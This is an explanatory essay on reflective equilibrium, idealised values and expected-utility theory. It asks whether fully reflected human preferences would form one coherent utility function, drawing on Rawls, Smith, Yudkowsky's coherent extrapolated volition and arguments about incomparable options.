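# Idealised human values in reflective equilibrium, and whether they form a coherent utility function

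## Reflective equilibrium, idealised values and utility functions

People change their minds about what matters when they learn a fact, hear a good argument or notice that two of their opinions conflict. Many philosophers think that a person should value what she would value once she had finished revising her opinions in this way. The values she would then hold are her idealised values. Some philosophers, and some researchers who want artificial intelligence to act on human values, also think that idealised values would be consistent enough to write down as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes.

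Reflective equilibrium comes from moral philosophy and, before that, the philosophy of logic, while utility functions come from decision theory, the study of rational choice. A person could in principle think her way to a stable moral outlook that no utility function describes, so it helps to understand the two ideas separately before asking whether they fit together.

### Reflective equilibrium

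In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked how anyone could justify a rule of inference. Any further rule cited in support would itself need justifying. Goodman answered that logicians use rules and particular inferences to correct each other. They revise a rule that would commit them to a conclusion they cannot accept, and they give up a particular inference that conflicts with a rule they are unwilling to revise. An essay on his work, *The New Riddle of Induction*, describes this as a feedback loop. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Goodman with the first version of the idea, and the political philosopher John Rawls with naming it and bringing it into ethics.

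Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether any reasonable procedure could settle at least some conflicts between people's interests, and whether rational inquiry could show that the procedure was reasonable. He started from a class of competent moral judges rather than from axioms, and looked for principles that would account for their conclusions. He conceded that such principles might not exist. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the method its familiar form, which starts from considered judgments. These are moral judgments made carefully and without obvious sources of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person making them must be reasonably well informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must not stand to gain or lose by the answer.

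Suppose Anna believes that people must always keep their promises, but also thinks she did right last week when she missed a lunch with a friend to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. She is far surer of her judgment about the cyclist, so she revises the principle to allow breaking a promise only when that would spare someone serious harm. Then she tries the new principle on another case. She once promised her uncle that she would give his books to the village school. He has since died, and she had been thinking that she might as well sell them, since he will never know. Selling the books would spare nobody serious harm, so the new principle implies that she must give them away. This time she finds the principle more convincing than her judgment, so she drops the judgment. Once no conflicts remain, she is in reflective equilibrium about promises.

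So far Anna has only matched a principle to her own opinions. Philosophers call the result a narrow reflective equilibrium. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight compares it to a grammar that describes how a person already speaks. Rawls wanted a more demanding kind, wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels worked out in detail. To reach it, Anna must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about people and society. She might ask why promises bind. Her duty to her uncle looks weaker if the point of promising is to let living people make plans, and stronger if the dead have interests.

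Daniels saw a danger of circularity here and proposed an independence constraint, which requires the background theories to have support from judgments other than the ones that already support the principle. Suppose Anna's only reason for thinking that the dead have interests is her conviction that she owes her uncle the gift. Her theory then adds no support for the principle, because both rest on the same judgment.

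Philosophers also disagree somewhat about which judgments to include at the start. Rawls let people set aside judgments they make with hesitation. Knight thinks this is a mistake and gives a counterexample. Two principles, P and Q, each imply a verdict on the same ten cases. Someone agrees with all ten of P's verdicts, though without much confidence, and agrees with only one of Q's, but is completely sure of that one. If she discards her hesitant judgments first, only the one supporting Q remains. Knight would include all eleven judgments and let her weigh them, which seems better if the aim is to find out what she thinks.

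### What an equilibrium is for

Philosophers use reflective equilibrium for two different purposes. Most of the literature, including Beisbart and Brun, treats it as an account of what justifies someone's beliefs. On this use, there may be a moral truth that Anna is trying to find, and her equilibrium is evidence about it, perhaps poor evidence. T. M. Scanlon, who defends the method, accepts that a well-informed person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still lack justification for the principles she reaches. Critics often raise the case of someone who starts out certain that morality requires killing at random and never loses that conviction. A defender of this first use can reply that he has reached equilibrium but is still mistaken about morality.

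Theories of idealised values need equilibrium for the second job, which is to determine what a person values. Something is one of Anna's values *because* she would accept it at the end of reflection, and there is no further fact about her values that she could still have wrong. Rawls left room for a reading like this when he wrote that the method is, "if you wish, a kind of psychology". On this reading, the random killer in equilibrium really does value killing, so other people need grounds for stopping him that don't depend on his being mistaken about his values.

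The difference matters most if Anna could reach more than one equilibrium. If equilibrium only justifies her views, she might have equally good grounds for two incompatible views, but the moral truth, if there is one, doesn't change. If equilibrium determines her values, she has nothing else to appeal to, so either she has two sets of values or she has no settled value on the points where the two equilibria differ.

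### Why idealise

The simplest reason to go by what a person would value, rather than what she values now, is that present wants can rest on mistakes. Suppose a woman wants her father to take the pills in the blue bottle because she believes they are his heart medicine, but the pharmacist has swapped the labels and these pills would make him ill. A helper who knows this could do what she asks, or what she would ask if she knew too. Hardly anyone would choose the first, and the woman herself would be appalled to learn that the helper had.

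This case is easy because her aim, her father's health, stays the same while her information improves. Often the aim itself rests on a mistake. A man may want the family next door to leave because years ago he blamed them for a theft that someone else committed, and by now he may want it for its own sake. If he learns who the thief was, he may stop wanting them to leave. Most defenders of idealisation would welcome that result too, but it is a bigger step because the correction changes what he wants, not just how to achieve it.

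An idealisation procedure is a specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning or reflection, whose result is supposed to show or determine what she values. Reflective equilibrium is one family of such procedures, which differ in how they handle mistakes. Knight requires a judgment to be free of factual and logical error to count as considered, which excludes mistaken judgments before the process begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many other defenders of reflective equilibrium prefer to sort good judgments from bad during the process, since what counts as an error may itself be in dispute. In the pills example, both approaches remove the false belief.

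How much else reflection may change makes a large difference. The philosopher Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative version of the method from a radical one. In the conservative version, a person revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and the strength of her initial commitments determines which ones she revises. DePaul remarks that once the initial judgments are in place, a machine could perhaps do the rest. In the radical version, she may revise whatever reflection leads her to revise, even a firmly held judgment that conflicted with nothing. Experiences as well as arguments can prompt these revisions. Knight, who sides with DePaul, gives the example of a white middle-class man who corrects for the narrowness of his upbringing by watching a film about the lives of black working-class women.

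Knight has a good reason for preferring the radical version, since the conservative version assumes that people already have all the moral insight they will ever get. But the radical version makes the question "what would she value after reflection?" much less definite, because someone has to specify which films she watches, in what order, and with whom she discusses them afterwards. In practice nobody completes either procedure, and Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the relevant principles and arguments. Claims about idealised values are therefore always claims about what someone would value if they completed the procedure.

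### Preferences and the four axioms

Decision theorists start from a person's preference relation, written A ≽ B when she regards option A as at least as good as option B. This relation defines two others. She strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, and she is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) when both hold.

Some economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take it to be a judgment that one option is better or more desirable, which then explains the choice. The second reading suits idealised values better, since reflection works on judgments. It also makes decision theory more demanding, because a person who has to choose will always choose something but may have no judgment about which option is better.

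The options include gambles, where [pA, (1−p)C] yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Preferences are coherent in the relevant sense when they satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
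| Independence | Mixing two options in the same proportion with a third does not change the preference between them. | For any C and any p above 0 and up to 1: A ≽ B if and only if [pA, (1−p)C] ≽ [pB, (1−p)C] |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then [pA, (1−p)C] ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Continuity implies that any outcome, however bad, is worth risking for a small gain if its probability is low enough. Many people reject continuity when they see this. Most say they wouldn't risk their lives for ten dollars. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the same people would accept the tiny risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

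In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows from the axioms. Take a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles over them, and suppose that only the final probabilities matter, so that a gamble whose prize is another gamble is worth the same as the single gamble it amounts to. Then a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome, such that for any gambles L and M

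L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

EU(L) is the expected utility of L, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. If u satisfies the theorem, so does any function u′ = a·u + b in which a is positive, and no other function does, so the zero point and unit of utility are matters of convention.

### Reading a utility off a gamble

The axioms concern comparisons, and the utility numbers come from comparisons between gambles, because a ranking of sure outcomes is not enough to determine them. Suppose a person ranks four outcomes, and we assign them 0, 2, 4 and 5 from worst to best. A coin toss between the middle two then averages 3, and a coin toss between the worst and the best averages 2.5. If we assigned the best outcome 10 instead, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but the second toss would average 5 and have the higher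 average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case with holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, which the theorem permits because the zero and the unit are free. Now offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities, and vary the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. Say this happens when the gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then

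u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

Had she been indifferent at a 1/10 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 0.1, barely better than Amsterdam.

The method also works for outcomes outside the original range, as Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. Suppose the traveller prefers Dublin to Cardiff, and is indifferent between Cardiff for certain and a fair coin toss between Amsterdam and Dublin. Cardiff has utility 1, so the toss must also have expected utility 1. Since Amsterdam has utility 0, Dublin must have utility 2. These utilities can be used to predict her choices about gambles she has not been asked about. A coin toss between Bangkok and Dublin has expected utility (0.75 + 2)/2 = 1.375, so if her preferences are coherent she will take it over Cardiff.

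Someone else could have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Bangkok then gets 4 and Dublin 9, and the toss between them gets 6.5, which still beats Cardiff. The two scales are related in the same way as Celsius and Fahrenheit. Schwarz notes that 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on either scale, and the same goes for "twice as good" with utilities. Comparisons between people fail for a similar reason. Two travellers could share every preference above even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other merely finds it less bad than Amsterdam, so the theorem gives no grounds for saying whose holiday matters more.

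### What the function represents

None of this requires a quantity of utility in the traveller's head. A pencil's length can be given as 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches, but neither number is part of the pencil. Schwarz similarly treats utilities as numbers that represent non-numerical facts, such as which gambles a person would accept. Someone can have coherent preferences without being good at arithmetic or having heard of expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also allows for taking utility as basic and deriving from it what a person should prefer. But neither the theorem nor the claim that idealised values form a utility function requires this. The claim is about the pattern of a person's preferences after reflection.

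How demanding the pattern is depends on how one describes the outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She slightly prefers giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly. This violates independence, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and so cannot be higher than both. Yet nothing seems wrong with the mother. Schwarz generally advises checking first whether the outcomes include everything the person cares about, and here they leave out fairness. To her, "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" are different outcomes. If they are assigned separate utilities, her preference no longer violates independence.

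The repair is sensible but a little too easy, because anyone who can split outcomes as finely as they like can interpret almost any choices as coherent preferences, including choices that look plainly confused.

### Four claims in one

The 2019 AI safety forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four hypotheses that researchers often discuss together. One is that the first artificial general intelligence will behave as if it were maximising some utility function. A second is that AI systems will do so more and more as they go far beyond human ability. A third is that utility functions are often useful models of people's current preferences. The fourth is named after coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and reflected further. This hypothesis is that, for any given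 person, there is some utility function V to which her values would converge if she had the appropriate time and resources for reflection.

The fourth hypothesis can be true even if the third is false. Experiments in which people choose inconsistently are evidence against utility functions as a description of how people choose today, but they are less direct evidence against a claim about people who have noticed the inconsistency and thought it over. One commenter on the post defends utility theory on these grounds, as an account of what people can coherently value on reflection.

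The fourth hypothesis is itself several claims, and adding the reason anyone cares about it makes four:

1. Reflection reaches an end point, a stable state in which more reflection of the same kind changes nothing.
2. The end point is unique, so that the person would arrive at the same values by any acceptable route.
3. Her preferences at the end point are coherent, in the sense of the four axioms.
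4. The resulting utility function deserves authority over what she, or anyone acting for her, should do.

A person might fail the first by endlessly changing her mind without any new facts to prompt it. She might pass the first but fail the second if the course of her reflection affects where it ends, which Rawls conceded was possible.

The third claim does not follow from the first two. Reflective equilibrium requires a person's judgments and principles to agree, and they can agree while leaving some comparisons open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing completeness, doubts that anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Anna could reach a single, stable equilibrium and still have no view on that comparison. So the third claim needs its own argument, for instance that incoherent preferences expose a person to money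 pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable to her but together leave her worse off by her own standards. It also needs a limit on how finely one may redescribe outcomes, because otherwise it would be true of nearly everyone and would not help an adviser.

The fourth claim is the only one about what anyone ought to do, and the post's hypothesis does not include it. The random killer shows why it is separate, since he might satisfy the first three claims, yet nobody would think that his utility function should guide a powerful machine. A milder doubt applies to ordinary people. Someone who learned that thirty years of films and arguments would leave her indifferent to her own children might reasonably ask why she should act on that indifference now. The woman with the pills, by contrast, would accept correction at once, because she can see that the corrected choice serves an aim she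 already has.

All four claims concern one person at a time. According to the post, Yudkowsky's original proposal also had everyone converging on roughly the same values. The post rightly treats this as a separate assumption, since two people could each have a unique and coherent end point and still want opposite things.

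## The view that full reflection ends in one utility function

Defenders of this view accept that people's present preferences are often incoherent, but think most of the incoherence would disappear if people examined their choices properly. Suppose Maria is choosing between three flats. After a bad night she prefers the quiet flat to the large one. The next day she measures her sofa and prefers the large flat to the cheap one. The day after that she checks her bank balance and prefers the cheap flat to the quiet one. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score the quiet flat above the large one, the large one above the cheap one, and the cheap one above the quiet one.

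But Maria has only compared two flats at a time, and she doesn't know that the cheap one is above a bar that closes at three in the morning. If she learned about the bar and spent a weekend thinking about noise, space and money together, she might well rank the quiet flat first, the large one second and the cheap one last. A utility function can represent that ranking.

The general argument has four premises:

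1. People's present preferences are incoherent because people lack information, decide in haste and make errors of reasoning.
2. Full reflection supplies the information, removes the haste and corrects the errors.
3. A person who had reflected fully would notice any incoherence that remained, and would not knowingly keep it.
4. A utility function can represent any coherent preferences.

It follows that, once a person has reflected fully, a utility function represents her values.

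Philosophers who define a person's good by her informed wants support the first two premises. Two works on artificial intelligence, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), also support them. Michael Smith supports part of the third in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), since he thinks that people are open to criticism when their desires don't form a coherent set. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* defends the third premise more directly. The fourth is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The word "coherent" is essential there because, as *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* points out, some preferences are so irregular that no utility function exists for them.

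### Informed preferences and ideal advisors

Muehlhauser and Helm count Richard Brandt (1979), Peter Railton (1986) and David Lewis (1989) among the philosophers who hold "ideal preference" or "full information" theories of value, which are based on a person's idealised values. The economist John Harsanyi also gave informed preferences priority over actual ones. Roderick Firth's ideal-observer theory (1952) is closely related, but it is based on how an ideal observer would react rather than on what an improved version of the person would want.

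A person could learn from an improved version of himself by copying what it does or by taking its advice. Smith shows why advice is better. Imagine a man who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate. His ideal counterpart feels no temptation and eats the apple. The real man is tempted, and can resist only by doing something painful, such as pinching himself. If the pinch would hurt more than the apple is worth, his counterpart would advise him to eat the chocolate, even though the counterpart would never eat it.

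Ideal-advisor theories make the first two premises attractive because they explain why the informed version of a person has any claim to speak for her. But an advisor could know everything relevant and still have wishes that violate the four axioms, so these theories don't establish the third premise.

### Where the incoherence comes from

Muehlhauser and Helm say that extrapolating a person's values may dissolve the contradictions in them, because people who notice a contradiction among their preferences sometimes change them to remove it. They also hypothesise that the contradictions arise because the brain has several systems for valuing options. A model-based system works out what an option would lead to, while a model-free system repeats whatever worked before, even when the situation has changed. For example, a woman who moved house last month might drive to her old address out of habit,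 even though she wants to go to her new home.

If habits like this cause the inconsistencies that economists observe, each person might have a "hidden" utility function in her model-based system which her behaviour obscures. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that researchers might be able to extract it directly. They are right to be cautious, because the model-based system's valuations may also be inconsistent. Maria's preferences among the flats were circular even though she thought about each pair.

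A parent commenting on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* raises another difficulty. The parent loves their children and likes chocolate, but is fed up with the children much more often than with chocolate. The preference for chocolate is therefore more consistent, yet the parent would want an AI to give more weight to the children. A defender of the argument can reply that reflection would discount passing moods. That seems right in this case, but the reply relies on a judgment about which feelings matter, and one could not reach that judgment by looking for the most consistent part of the parent's psychology alone.

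### What people can coherently value

The third premise requires a reflective person to care about coherence. In the same discussion, the commenter who treats utility theory as an account of what people can coherently value on reflection argues that such a person would have good reason to do so. If an AI system is meant to follow the values people would endorse after idealised reflection, one might expect those values to be coherent.

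The commenter bases this expectation on arguments for expected utility, including money pumps and Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. The usual example of someone who acted on such arguments is the statistician Leonard Savage, who revised his own choices when he saw that they violated an axiom.

Prospect theory models how people actually choose, and it fits experiments better than expected utility does. But the commenter knows of no argument that anyone should *want* their preferences to have the form it describes. The commenter does know of such arguments for expected utility, and because of them is "somewhat happy" to have a utility function stand in for preferences that "are not really like this".

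That is a modest endorsement, and the commenter later admits to not being fully convinced by the arguments. Another participant says economists really adopted utility because it makes the mathematics tractable and because they envied physics. Those motives are a reason not to treat economists' agreement as evidence for the money-pump argument, though they don't affect whether the argument is sound.

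The participants also disagree about the fourth premise. One objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from gambles with known probabilities, whereas in life people have to estimate them. This participant prefers theorems that derive both a person's probabilities and her utilities from the requirement that she be coherent.

Another replies that one source of agreed chances, such as a fair coin, is enough to measure the rest. Suppose someone prefers prize A to prize B. Offer her a gamble with a 60% chance of A and otherwise B, and a second gamble that pays A if it rains tomorrow and B if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between the two, she is treating rain as 60% likely. But if she can't compare the gambles at all, she violates completeness and the method yields no probability.

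### Smith on convergence

The argument so far does not show that any two people would have the same utility function. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith defended the much stronger claim that all fully rational agents would converge in what they desire for its own sake. In his 2024 paper, he restates the argument and explains why he has given it up.

The argument begins with desires that are immune to reasoned criticism. To have such desires, a person must know how to achieve her ends. The strength of her desire for each means must reflect how much she wants the end and how confident she is that the means will work, much as expected utility multiplies value by probability. Finally, the things she wants for their own sake must form a general, unified and coherent set. Smith does not derive the four axioms from this last condition, and he uses "coherent" in a looser sense than decision theorists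 do.

Two people could meet all these conditions and still want different things. Smith thought this would make morality relative to each person's desires, so in 1994 he added the condition that everyone who met the other conditions would converge on the same desires. He required this convergence among all possible rational beings, because agreement among actual people could be an accident. Even if everybody alive happened to want only pleasure, everybody in some other possible world might have wanted only something else.

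Smith expected moral argument to bring this about. When a coherent person becomes convinced that something is desirable, she comes to desire it. He thought that as religious thinking declined and people got better at critical thinking, their arguments would improve, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge, and their desires would then converge too.

In the 2024 paper, Smith calls this attempt a failure and credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with the objection that reflective equilibrium is only as good as the judgments that go into it. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, based on the utilitarian Peter Singer and on Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises with care, finds grounds for rejecting them, and reaches equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon does not. If ideal reasoners converge, at least one of them must have gone wrong.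 But Smith cannot tell which without already knowing what is desirable, and convergence was supposed to establish that. In 1994 he had blamed such failures on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not say what counts as either without assuming what is desirable.

Smith still believes in a narrower convergence and has a new argument for it. An ideal agent reliably does what she has most reason to do, both in her actual circumstances and in others she might have faced. Conflicting desires make her less reliable. Her desires at twenty may lead her to ruin what she will want at sixty, and other people may get in her way. Ideal agents are more reliable if they all want everyone to be able to satisfy their desires and to learn how, and if each of them wants not to interfere with anyone who is doing so. Smith concludes that having these two desires, to help and not to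 interfere, is part of being an ideal agent. His reason for defining ideal agents this way, that it makes them more reliable, is independent of the convergence he is arguing for. He leaves the argument that no rival definition does better for another occasion.

Smith now thinks it was a mistake to demand convergence outside these two desires. Ideal agents may live very differently, and the same agent may live differently at different times. He also concedes that his argument leaves the content and weight of the shared desires "extremely vague". A utility function would have to specify how much interference is acceptable for a given amount of help, and Smith expects that people will need social rules to decide some of this. His revised view therefore doesn't give ideal agents a common utility function, even though they all share the two desires.

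### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky arrived at idealised values from a practical question, which was what a very powerful AI should do. He begins with a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but there is a sense in which he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To work out someone's volition in harder cases, the AI would predict what the person would want under four conditions:

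- He knew more, as Fred would if he could see into the boxes.
- He thought faster. A man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see and prefer a much simpler way.
- He were more the person he wishes he were.
- He had grown up farther together with other people, since nobody develops alone in a padded cell.

The third condition allows the largest changes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve must be stopped from hurting others. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded as he wishes, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder. Fred's meta-preference, his wish about what kind of person to be, overrules a strong present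 desire.

The proposal risks circularity, because the AI would need a definition of wisdom to know what a wiser Fred would want. Yudkowsky's solution is for the AI to work out which definition of wisdom Fred would choose if he knew more and thought faster, then which definition that wiser Fred would choose, and so on until the answer stops changing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, instead describes three directions of improvement: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others.

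Yudkowsky names three ways extrapolation can go badly. *Spread* occurs when a person's volition is random or unpredictable, as when she has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* occurs when her volition is inconsistent, as when she would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't get one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree with it, at a medium distance she would need a long education before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

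A person has no single end point if spread remains after full reflection, and her preferences are incoherent if muddle remains. Distance is a problem even when the answer is definite and consistent, because she may see no reason to act on a value that means nothing to her. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He would not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but he would probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

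### How much coherence Yudkowsky claimed

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the proposal's name suggests. He writes that any given human is inconsistent under reflection and that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions". He uses "coherence" mainly to mean agreement *between* people. Many people's volitions must strongly agree, with little muddle or spread on the point in question and no strong opposition. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI should keep options open where people's volitions diverge.

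The proposal could therefore work even if no individual's idealised values formed a complete ranking, as long as people agreed on enough important matters. A wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong derives the AI's utility function from the desires on which people converge. The existence of that function would not show that each person has one.

Yudkowsky did hope for a good deal of agreement, because some disputes come from different guesses about facts, some from poor thinking, and some from impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes agree. He presents these as reasons for hope, not as proof. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense,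 in which case the AI should shut down safely rather than guess. He also allows that different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that gave people a good place to live.

*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) compares the process to Rawls's reflective equilibrium but says it need not produce complete agreement. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. Arbital similarly expects people to agree that no AI should turn them into paperclips but to disagree about pizza toppings, which it would have the AI leave alone. If a procedure found no agreement even about the paperclips, Arbital would suspect that someone had defined volition badly. That suspicion is reasonable in such an extreme case,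 but anyone who changed the procedure after every failure of coherence would never learn whether people's values were coherent.

Arbital also considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One option is to give him what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular, but his answer might vary wildly with how someone explained the problem. In that case, Arbital suggests giving him what he would pick from all three at once, or what he would enjoy most, or just letting him choose. These methods could lead to different pizzas. Maria has a similar problem with the flats if the bar turns out not to bother her. She can see that she must give up at least one of her three preferences, but coherence alone does not determine which.

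### What the argument assumes

The case needs the four claims behind the 2019 post's hypothesis: that reflection reaches an end point, that the end point is unique, that the person's preferences there are coherent, and that the resulting utility function has authority. It also needs the following:

1. The incoherence in a person's present preferences comes from mistakes, and not from values that would still conflict if she understood them perfectly.
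2. Her present psychology is definite enough to give the procedure something to improve.
3. Someone can specify what counts as better information, better reasoning and being more the person she wishes she were, without first deciding what she ought to value.

A single utility function for all of humanity would also require either agreement between people's end points or an acceptable way to combine them.

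## The view that reflected values leave some options unranked

A person could reflect fully, make no mistakes, and still have no preference between some of her options. Philosophers who hold this view can agree that reflection would remove incoherence like Maria's circular preferences among the flats, but they deny that it must also produce a complete ranking. Without a complete ranking, no single utility function can represent the person's values.

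### The small-improvement argument

Leila could become a clarinettist or a lawyer. She has imagined both careers in as much detail as she likes, and she still prefers neither. Then she imagines the same clarinet career with ten dollars a year more in pay. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, trace this kind of argument to Ronald de Sousa, who used it against the completeness axiom in 1974. The version with these two careers comes from Ruth Chang, who adapted it from Joseph Raz. It has three premises:

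1. Leila does not prefer the clarinet career to the law career, or the law career to the clarinet career.
2. She prefers the clarinet career with the extra ten dollars to the clarinet career without it.
3. She does not prefer the clarinet career with the extra ten dollars to the law career.

If she were indifferent between the original careers, the clarinet career would be exactly as good as law. The better-paid clarinet career is better than the original one, so by transitivity it would also be better than law, which contradicts the third premise. If both careers had a utility of 5, for example, anything that raised the clarinet career above 5 would also raise it above law. Similarly, someone indifferent between two ten-dollar notes would prefer whichever came with an extra cent.

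So Leila has no preference between the careers and is not indifferent either. She has a preferential gap, which means that she lacks a preference and a small improvement to one option does not give her one. Completeness allows only preference or indifference, so her preferences violate it.

One objection is that Leila may not know which career is better. Ten dollars wouldn't remove that doubt, so her attitudes would look the same as if the careers were unranked. Someone who treats reflection as evidence about an independent truth can make this objection, but it is much harder to make if reflection determines what Leila values, because she would then have nothing left to be ignorant of.

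### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

Raz holds that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good. He calls such options incommensurable or incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that he uses the two words interchangeably. The entry reserves "incommensurable" for values that lack a common cardinal scale, and "incomparable" for pairs to which no positive relation, such as "better than", applies. The distinction is useful because Leila might be able to rank two careers without being able to measure how much better one is.

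In *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) denies that options are ever incomparable. She thinks things can be compared in more ways than philosophers usually suppose, and she calls the extra relation parity. Two careers on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. One argument for parity starts with a hopeless clarinettist's career, which is plainly worse than a good lawyer's. If we improve the clarinettist's career in tiny steps, it seems odd that one of those steps should make the two careers impossible to compare.

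Whether Raz or Chang is right makes no difference to finding a utility function. Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so there is no fourth relation to represent parity.

John Broome's explanation is that "better than" is vague, much as "bald" is. If the clarinettist's pay rose by ten dollars at a time until her career was clearly better than the lawyer's, hardly anyone would think there was an exact salary at which it became better. Broome argues that this vagueness rules out incomparability. His main premise, the collapsing principle, implies that if law is not better than the clarinet, and it is not definitely false that the clarinet is better, then the clarinet is better. A range of salaries at which the careers were incomparable would therefore need a sharp upper edge, because at any vague edge the principle would make the clarinet career better.

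Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the collapsing principle dubious, and Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is vague whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier. But by the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The principle therefore implies that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is absurd.

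Vagueness might still explain Leila's case without Broome's principle. Chang objects that we may settle a borderline case of "bald" however we like, whereas someone torn between two careers still faces a real question about how to settle it. Dorr and colleagues reply by imagining a long series of alternating clarinet and law careers that runs from bad to good, each so close in merit to the next that Leila can't rank them. "Good" must start to apply somewhere in the series, yet she will resist saying of any neighbouring pair that one career is good and the other isn't. She can't comfortably choose that point arbitrarily either, even though "good career" is clearly vague.

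I think this answers Chang's objection, but it gives little support to the claim that reflection ends in a utility function. If Leila's case is vague, there are many precise rankings of her options, and nothing makes any one of them hers. Each ranking might be complete, but an adviser who asked for her utility function would find no single answer.

### Representing the gaps

Mathematicians can describe preferences like Leila's with several utility functions at once. Suppose u₁ gives most weight to creative freedom and u₂ to financial security. Each extra $1,000 a year adds 0.1 to both.

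| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clarinet | 6 | 2 |
| Clarinet with $10 more | 6.001 | 2.001 |
| Law | 3 | 5 |

Leila regards one option as at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both functions. The better-paid clarinet career scores higher than the original on both, so she prefers it. The functions rank clarinet and law in opposite orders, with or without the extra ten dollars, so she leaves those two careers unranked. But if the clarinet career paid $30,000 more, it would score 9 on u₁ and 5 on u₂, beating law on u₁ and tying with it on u₂, and she would prefer it.

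In general, let U be a set of utility functions, and write E_u(p) for the expected value of the gamble p according to u. Then

p ≽ q if and only if E_u(p) ≥ E_u(q) for every u in U.

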